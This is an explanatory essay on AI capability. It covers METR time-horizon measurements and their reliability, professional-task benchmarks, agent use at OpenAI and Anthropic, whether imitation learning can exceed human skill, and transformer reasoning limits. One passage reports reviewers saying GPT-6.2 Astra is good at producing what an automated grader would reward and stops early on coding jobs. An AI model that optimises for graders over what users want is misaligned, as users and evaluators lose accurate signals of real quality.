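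Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

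### How reliable is a model with a five-hour horizon?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to METR's chart on the grounds that an employee who failed half of all five-hour assignments would not keep the job for long. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability has always been the main problem with these systems and that a 50 per cent success standard does not address it.

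Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. It was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. On METR's curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the length of the task. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, so 4 = (289/27)^b, which gives b = 0.585. At 99 per cent the odds are 99 to 1, so the task must be shorter than 289 minutes by a factor of 99^(1/0.585), or about 2,600, which gives a horizon of just under 7 seconds. The same calculation gives just under 7 minutes at 90 per cent and just under 2 minutes at 95 per cent.

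The 7-second estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because a small error in the 80 per cent horizon becomes a large one at 99 per cent. If the 80 per cent horizon had been 54 minutes, the 99 per cent horizon would be about 67 seconds, ten times as long. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the estimate, since a model can't reach 99 per cent on a set in which 2 per cent of the tasks are impossible. METR cites this sensitivity as one reason it doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, and adds that the measurement would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

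The shape of the curve is doubtful too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models, while difficulty rises almost linearly outside that range. The 27-minute reading lies inside the flat stretch, so a straight line through it predicts performance on shorter tasks poorly. GPT-5's failures were also concentrated on particular tasks, so a shallow curve may reflect differences between tasks more than random errors.

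Marcus is right that nobody has shown 99 per cent reliability on long tasks, but the 80 per cent horizon has risen as well as the 50 per cent one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours. That is about nine times the figure METR had published for Opus 4.5 less than five months earlier, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks. METR finds similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent and expects the same at higher levels.

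### Tests closer to a job

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them contrived and says the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR accepts that these differences matter. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when the researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

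The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who needs much longer than someone who already knows the project. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. The figure also doesn't apply to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similarly exponential trends in areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons differed widely.

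The November report tests judgement more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a job its own staff do, and that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they are closer to a senior researcher's work than debugging a program with a known answer.

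GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, compares models with professionals across 44 occupations. An experienced professional supplies a task and a finished product, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compare that product with the model's version without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the time, and graders rated just under half of its work as good as or better than the professional's. The instructions are complete and the model gets one try, so GDPval doesn't test whether a model can work out what a client wants.

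The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month later, tests agents on 240 freelance projects, many of which call for video, audio or three-dimensional design. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at release met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. That agent is now more than a year old, so its score doesn't show what current models can do. But models that came close to professionals on GDPval's well-specified documents failed almost completely on these whole projects.

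Models have since improved on professional tasks, though much of the evidence comes from their makers. OpenAI has an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor while generating 22 per cent fewer tokens. The announcement also includes a result that bears on reliability. On AA-AnalystAgent, which requires models to find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. An analyst who relied on it would still have to check every answer, because they couldn't tell in advance which questions were in the other 37.5 per cent.

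### What happens inside AI companies

AI companies offer the most favourable conditions for models to do a person's work, because their staff know the models well and can spend enormous sums on using the newest ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, so about two-thirds of these longer tasks still failed or needed a person.

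The success rate depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs but 35 per cent when launching them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the report, also gives rates of 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building environments to train and test models. The rate was 25 per cent for code that runs and serves models.

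These percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's chart. If the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale) and success follows METR's curve, the 50 per cent horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon barely changed, from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve based on two points is uncertain, especially below two hours, but the result suggests that agents are completing more of the long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

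Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the more detailed figures. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend using general benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

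Part of that gap comes from how long METR's human testers took. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as they did. A full tenfold difference would shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. But there is no sign that agents can do a day of ordinary research work 80% of the time.

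OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value agents highly. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The company asked staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. Agents can be worth that much without replacing anyone, since a researcher can run several at once and discard the failures. The agents' work still needs close supervision because assignments that look finished can contain serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

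Anthropic staff reported even larger gains in informal polls, where those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, treated the polls as very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the measure covers easily checked tasks and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Even if the polls were accurate, the company as a whole would not speed up as much as each person's tasks, because experiments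 still take time and computing power.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also compared agents and people by cost, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six models, with up to $10,000 each, started from a version that was already highly tuned. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The agents could compete with people only on small budgets, although newer models may do better.

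### Use in other firms

Outside the AI companies, an effect should appear first in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is one step in producing software. If a programmer writes twice as much but colleagues still have to review, test and agree on it, much of the extra code will wait for them or add little that users want.

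Adoption is also gradual. The share of American firms that reported using AI in a Census Bureau survey rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Those figures count any use, from occasional drafting to agents that run for days. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, argues that a record such as Mythos Preview's won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

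### Why scores run ahead of usefulness

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the way developers train models explains much of the gap. In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the model's high test scores. Pretraining uses all the text available, but in reinforcement learning developers must choose which tasks to train on. Sutskever suspects they take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on at release. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on those tests and on similar work, but less well on other work.

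Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first.

Patel suggested that developers could respond by training on a wider range of tasks, including building good applications as well as winning contests. If those tasks cover enough of the economy, weak generalisation may matter less. Such training is harder where nobody can quickly tell good work from bad, as in choosing a research direction, and METR's results on judgement suggest that training has not yet solved the problem. OpenAI's figures show that models also struggle with some work in coding, a field on which developers train them heavily. Agents completed only a quarter of the tasks that involved code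 for serving models.

Another part of the gap may exist because most language models don't learn on the job. A new employee makes mistakes, gets corrected and becomes more useful over several months. Most language models keep the same parameters after release, so whatever they learn about a company has to fit in the text they receive with each request. A harness can supply notes and records of earlier work, which helps, but much of the important knowledge is never written down. Sutskever's company plans a model that continues to learn after release.

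Firms may also be slow to adopt agents because they have to reorganise work, decide who is responsible for errors and give agents access to their systems, though Sutskever expects strong economic pressure to spread the technology. Slow adoption could explain why capable models have had little effect on the economy so far, but not why OpenAI's researchers, who have adopted agents eagerly, still have to finish most of the longer tasks themselves.

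The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows how the gap looks to users. OpenAI reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, at about 5 per cent of the cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in his review that it has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing what an automated grader would reward. The media company Every tested it on coding, writing and design, and none of the testers switched to it. They found that it stopped too early when asked to build a complete program.

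Other users were delighted with Astra, especially its mathematics. One said it finished a project he had been working on with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months. These reports conflict and come from people who chose to post them, but most of the praise is for hard, well-defined problems and most of the complaints are about open-ended work. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that he still uses Opus 5.5 for most things. Several people in his review have settled on explaining the job to another model, which passes the difficult parts to Astra.

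## Can a model that learns by imitating people become better than they are?

Whether language models can outperform the people they learned from depends partly on how they learn. In *On the future of language models*, Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a case for a slowdown in progress near the best human performance that relies on what a base model learns to do.

He starts from a common view in AI, that human ability is not a special level, so a system that approaches it quickly will probably pass it quickly. This makes sense for a chess program that improves by winning games. A base model, however, gets its abilities by imitating what people write. Once it can continue a legal opinion as well as the best lawyers, further training would mainly improve its predictions of what lawyers write, including their mistakes.

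Cotton-Barratt applies this to abilities that a model picks up from text, such as knowing the law or giving strategic advice. He makes an exception for abilities of the training process itself, such as learning a language or generalising from patterns, which could far exceed human level.

### What is lost between human writing and a real model

On Cotton-Barratt's account, a perfect emulator of human writing would be superhuman. He compares real models with two ideal ones. The first, WOmega, perfectly predicts human writing, including writing from worlds that differ slightly from ours or lie slightly in the future. To continue a long text perfectly, it would have to infer a great deal about the author's psychology. He thinks it would probably also have more implicit knowledge of the world than humanity has, and could tell which new scientific theories are plausible continuations of current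 work.

WText is the best neural network that anyone could train on the text that exists, using perhaps all of today's computing power for a year. WText lacks much of WOmega's ability. It can't run detailed simulations of people or physical systems, or work out much about subjects that people have described rarely or badly. Actual models are weaker still, because developers train smaller networks on less text and stop before the networks have learned all they could.

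The ceiling therefore depends on how much ability these steps remove. Cotton-Barratt judged in late 2023 that actual models generally performed below human experts, but he expected WText to be good at predicting people and to know a lot about the world. He does not claim in his sequence that the best achievable model would be exactly at human level.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

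Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023) that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. The internet probably contains lists in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The person who wrote that line could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With large enough primes, no known method can do this on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time, so a perfect predictor would need an ability that the writer never used.

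Yudkowsky thinks the same asymmetry exists in ordinary text. People make mistakes without trying, but a predictor must work out which mistake a particular person will make. Authors spend days on a passage that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. He concludes that the models' training task is harder than being a human.

A critic replied under the essay that the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to what a limited system will learn from it. People would gain from predicting lottery numbers, but nobody learns to do it. A model also has finite resources, and predicting someone's random slips would waste them. The easiest way to predict systematic errors may be to copy the process that produced them, which is still imitation.

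The example of prime factors shows how weak the incentive can be. Suppose one token in a billion belongs to such a factor, and the model can only guess among 1,000 equally likely possibilities. Perfect factoring would reduce the loss on each of those tokens by ln(1,000), or about 6.9, and the average loss over all tokens by about 7 billionths. Training favours that improvement in principle, but almost any other improvement would reduce the average loss more.

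Yudkowsky answered that he meant only to rebut the claim that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it, and his critic agreed that the claim is wrong. Their exchange leaves no proof that imitation limits a model to human ability, since a model could still lower its loss beyond that level, but it also gives no reason to expect that a real model will surpass humans.

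Language models passed people some time ago at next-token prediction, the task they are trained on. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) reports two experiments in which people did consistently worse than relatively small models, one measuring how often the top guess was right and the other the probabilities assigned to the text. It also cites an earlier comparison in which 50 people together guessed the next word correctly 28 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for GPT-2. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models predict upcoming words so much better than readers do that they have become worse at explaining how people read. But better prediction does not by itself make a model better than people at the tasks its users care about, since small models were already better predictors when they were still worse than people at answering questions and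 writing code.

### Text that records more than its authors know

The imitation argument is weakest for text whose content doesn't come from human skill. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Even if a person typed the games onto the internet, a model that predicted them perfectly would have to play like Stockfish. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay makes the same point about a transformer trained on the output of weather stations, whose accuracy would have no particular connection to how well people predict the weather.

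The results section of a scientific paper lies somewhere in between, since a person writes it but an experiment determines the findings. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduces BrainBench, which tests this case. Neuroscientists and models saw two versions of an abstract, one with its finding altered, and had to pick the original. The models did better than the experts, and a model tuned on the neuroscience literature did better still.

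*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) took a model's choice to be the version with the lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Models trained on text written backwards also did very well, so the skill does not require reading the way people do. BrainBench is good evidence that a predictor can learn patterns across a literature that no expert has fully absorbed. However, recognising the more likely of two findings is much easier than proposing the right one unaided.

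A model that has learned something people don't know may still answer a question as a person would. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the most likely continuation is an astronomer's answer, including the astronomer's errors. If the text instead begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is the true position. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had found such a pattern.

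### How a vote can beat the voters

A great many people wrote most of the text that teaches a model law, medicine or programming, and a group can be more accurate than its members. Suppose three experts each answer 60 per cent of questions with two possible answers correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent, so a majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such experts, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

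The gain from voting depends on the experts making their errors independently. If all three make the same errors, the vote is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as each expert alone. The gain also depends on each expert being right more often than wrong. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, voting lowers the group's accuracy to 35.2 per cent.

A model trained on all three experts' answers learns what share of them gave each answer. When two of the three are right, it assigns the correct answer a probability of two-thirds. The answer the user gets depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how the software picks from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the software picks each answer with the probability the model assigned it. At a lower temperature τ, it usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add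 up to one. Odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1,024 to 1 at 0.1. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable answer, which here is the majority's.

| Experts who are right | Share of questions | Chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 | Near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 33% | 0% |
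| 0 | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 100% | 60% | 64.8% |

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) turns this idea into a general theorem. The paper defines a model as transcending its sources if its average reward on a test exceeds that of the best single expert, or R(model) > max R(fᵢ). Here fᵢ gives the probabilities with which expert i produces each output, and the reward measures an output's quality, such as a chess move's effect on the chance of winning. The theorem assumes unlimited training data, a model that can fit any pattern, and k experts who are equally likely to have labelled any given input.

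Under those assumptions, the model learns the exact average of the experts' probabilities. Its reward at temperature 1 is then the average of their rewards, (1/k) × ΣR(fᵢ), which can't exceed the highest of them. So an exact imitator does no better than its best source, as the imitation argument claims.

The argument fails at lower temperatures, because the model no longer reproduces the experts' average. As the temperature approaches zero, the reward approaches that of always choosing the most probable output. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always choosing that output earns more reward than the best expert, so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one but has the same limit.) A model can even surpass a single teacher this way, if the teacher knows the right answers but sometimes responds at random.

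A model can also surpass a group of specialists by imitating them. For example, two experts might answer questions that each have ten possible answers. Each expert knows the answers to a different half of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so each scores 55 per cent. On every question, the average of the two gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent and each wrong answer 5 per cent, so a model that always picks the most probable answer scores 100 per cent. But if the expert who doesn't know always gives the same wrong answer, that answer ties with the right one. If two experts give the same wrong answer and only one knows the right one, the model picks the wrong answer.

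### Chess players under a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem by training transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in human chess games. The games came from about a billion played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The models received only the moves and results as text, without the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings. The researchers set a maximum rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500 for each model and removed all games by players above it. The average Lichess player is rated about 1500.

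Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced strengths, and forfeited a game if it made no legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At temperature 1, they did not surpass the players they learned from, which is what the theorem predicts. This was the first controlled demonstration that a model trained only to predict people's moves can play better than any of those people.

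The improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8 to about 40 per cent, and the model chose Stockfish's preferred move about 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent. The chance of winning changed little in most positions but rose by more than five points in some. This fits the idea that lowering the temperature acts like a vote among weak players, which removes blunders because the players mostly find reasonable moves and blunder at different moments.

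The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. The researchers think this is because a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500- and 2000-rated players. Better players share more of their weaknesses, and a vote can't remove a shared weakness. The researchers checked this by measuring how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found that variety fell as the cap rose. But the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

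Three data points can't rule out other explanations. All three models ended up at about the same strength, so they may have stopped at 1500 because they were small or because it is difficult to track the board from a list of moves. Prediction alone can go further with other data. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a newer chess transformer, trained only to predict moves, reached 1837 Elo. It won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7 against the model capped at 1500. Its developers expected a large gap because the older model had learned only from weaker players. The match is not evidence that the new model surpassed its own sources.

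An earlier case supports the explanation based on mistakes. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a shorter account also called *Transcendence*, say the idea came from Maia 1, a different kind of network that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but played at about 1500. Again, the gain was from weak play to average play.

Chess also suits this method unusually well, because each move is a complete decision and players choose from a short list of moves. In prose, people can word the same correct answer in many ways, so their votes are split among the wordings. Choosing the most probable next token also may not lead to the most probable complete answer. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but those answers were short, and they did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

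### Combining what specialists know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill denoising, the model removes their independent errors, as in the chess experiment. In skill selection, it answers each question the way the relevant specialist would. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge from several people to answer a question that none of them could answer.

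They tested each on an invented world of fictional people, places and facts, so that the models could not already know the answers. Each simulated expert held some true and some false beliefs and wrote paragraphs about them. In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts. A model trained on the writing of 100 of these experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20 per cent at temperature 1. The experts' false beliefs differed, so the correct answer could be the most common one even though most experts were wrong.

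Selection works even when people share misconceptions, provided that they write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's reward on a question and g is the probability that the text on that question came from that expert. In words, the better expert on a topic must tend to be the one who writes about it.

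For example, suppose two experts are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 70 per cent. If each expert writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that imitates the text exactly scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent, even at temperature 1. Zhang's impossibility result does not apply because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to write about everything. If each expert wrote half the text in both fields, the model would score 70 per cent.

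Real writing often meets this condition, since hydrologists write more about groundwater than others do. But astrologers write most of the text about star signs. Cunningham notes that a model answers astrology questions like an astrologer, and that imitation gives poor results wherever the people who write the most about a subject are the least accurate.

Generalisation proved much harder. One expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that town. The test question asks who governs the person's birthplace. A model with a billion parameters learned nearly all the individual facts, but it correctly answered only 34 per cent of these combined questions, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing rules. Rephrasing the training text in varied ways raised accuracy to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60 per cent,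 because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

### Asking for an author who never existed

In a March 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever proposed a more ambitious way past the ceiling, which is to ask a sufficiently capable base model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He shared the view that prediction forces understanding, and argued that a model that grasps the thoughts and feelings behind people's writing could work out how someone far more able would behave. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

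To imitate someone better than anyone in its training text, a model has to extrapolate. This is reasonable only if the text shows how more and less able people differ and the same pattern continues beyond the best of them. Suppose weak chess players blunder once in ten moves and better ones once in twenty. A model could plausibly extend the pattern to a player who blunders once in a hundred, because that player makes familiar good moves more consistently. Extending it to a player with a new strategy is much less reliable, because nothing in the weaker players' games indicates what that strategy would be.

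The best precedent is a model called the Decision Transformer, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, learned from sequences of actions, each scored by how well it turned out. When its developers prompted it for a higher score than any in the training data, it outperformed the best sequence it had seen. Ordinary text, however, rarely comes with a reliable score for insight. A model can learn what people regard as insightful, but people are poor judges of ideas beyond their own understanding.

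Cotton-Barratt's description of WOmega suggests how the request could fail. He argues that if a text begins to describe a radically new science, even a perfect predictor may treat it as fiction or error, because most human texts that begin like that are one or the other. The comments on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* include a suggestion to prompt a model with the claim that a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis follows. This has the same problem, because a good predictor would take into account that most texts making this claim contain a wrong proof. Sutskever's method could still draw out a model's best work, but he gave no experiment in which it produced an insight that no contributor had.

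### Right where nobody else is

Cunningham distinguishes two standards that people often confuse. A model meets the "strong" standard if its average error is smaller than the best single person's. It meets the "super-strong" standard if it does at least as well on every question as the person who is best at that question. Denoising and selection can meet the strong standard, but they can't produce a correct answer that none of their sources gave, as the table shows in the row where no expert is correct. Cunningham argues that to meet the super-strong standard, a model would have to combine knowledge in new ways, recognise patterns that people miss, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

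The strong standard already allows a model to surpass people in breadth and speed. A model that only matched a good specialist in each field, from law to hydrology to cryptography, would have greater breadth than any person. Cunningham cites GPT-3, which wrote fairly good Catalan after training on only 35 million words of it, and could therefore answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. A model can also produce in minutes the kind of text that took people days to write.

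Removing errors matters most in long tasks, where errors compound, as in LeCun's argument. A person who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will get a whole 40-step argument right about 13 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to about 67 per cent. A model that used only familiar kinds of reasoning, but more reliably, might therefore produce new results by completing arguments that none of its sources had completed. The chess experiment measured only better play, so it does not show that this happens.

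It is less clear whether imitation can give a model knowledge that no contributor had. The combined facts in Abreu's experiment were new to every expert, but each followed directly from two facts that experts had written down. Even so, the model missed most of them unless it could write out the steps. Abreu and colleagues say that their taxonomy does not cover the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. By 2024 a reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay had called the question of pure prediction academic, because developers had added so many other kinds of training. Today's models have also learned from rewards, so we can't tell from their discoveries what imitation alone can do.

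## Does the design of the transformer limit how far it can reason?

Yann LeCun objects to language models partly because of their design. He argues that a transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each token, and that small errors build up over a long answer. Mathematicians can prove a version of the first objection, and experimenters can test the assumptions behind the second.

### A fixed number of steps

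A transformer with 100 layers computes each token in 100 stages. At each stage it works on every position in the text at once, so a longer text adds parallel work but no stages. This is a handicap when each step of a problem needs the result of the previous one.

Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are layers of simple gates. All the gates in a layer work at the same time. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, and the gates include majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are on. Addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC0.

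A standard transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0, according to proofs summarised in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The proofs hold for any parameters that training produces, as long as the numbers inside the network have limited precision. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought lead to the same class.

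Shuffled cups show what this leaves out. Five cups stand in the order A B C D E. Swapping the first and third gives C B A D E, swapping the third and fifth gives C B E D A, and swapping the first and second gives B C E D A. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a simple machine with 120 states could follow any list of swaps. But with five or more cups, the task is as hard as simulating any machine with a fixed number of states. Merrill and Sabharwal list such simulations among the tasks that a transformer can't do in a single pass for inputs of every length. (This assumes that TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.)

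The theorem concerns lists of unlimited length. A solver can combine swaps 1 and 2 at the same time as swaps 3 and 4, then combine the results. This way, 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. A network with 100 layers may well have room for 20 rounds, so the theorem doesn't rule out handling lists of practical length. Some other problems, such as working out everything that follows from a large set of if-then rules, are worse because nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

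### What written steps add

A model that writes a chain of thought runs the whole network again for every token it writes. It can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much this helps a transformer, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
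|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Multiplying two numbers |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory | No known problem that benefits |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Following the cups |
| About n² | Some problems about networks as well | Finding whether a one-way road network connects two towns |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Drawing every conclusion from a set of if-then rules |

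Their proof constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. The tokens record what the machine did, and the transformer uses attention to retrieve what the machine last stored at a given location. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* adds that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens it can write. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues, which shows that writing out steps lets a network of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise require more layers as the problems grew.

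LeCun's objection is therefore correct about a single token but not about a whole answer, because a model can write more tokens for a harder question. The extra tokens cost money, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that anyone could afford to run a large model for the longest chains in their theorem.

### What training finds

The theorems about written steps prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Their proofs also use an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among some positions and ignores the others, and a slightly modified way of normalising the numbers between layers.

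Early models fell far short of what the theorems allow. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries on multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles and a small optimisation problem. GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent calculations grew longer, according to Merrill and Sabharwal's summary. Dziri's group concluded that the models were mostly matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training. GPT-4's failures at multiplication are better evidence of weak generalisation than of a limit in the architecture, though people often cite the study as evidence of such a limit. Multiplication is in TC0, so the theorem about single passes can't explain those failures.

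Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar gap with addition. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words, then a list of those words, and asked for the sum of their numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) failed on lists of more than six words. A network can add numbers in parallel, so the fixed number of layers doesn't account for this either.

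Models did much better when they wrote out their steps. DeepSeek-R1, the version of V3 trained to reason at length, handled more than 100 words. Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest list that each leading model could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are all transformers, so their wide differences probably come more from training than from the basic design.

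### Does one wrong token ruin the answer?

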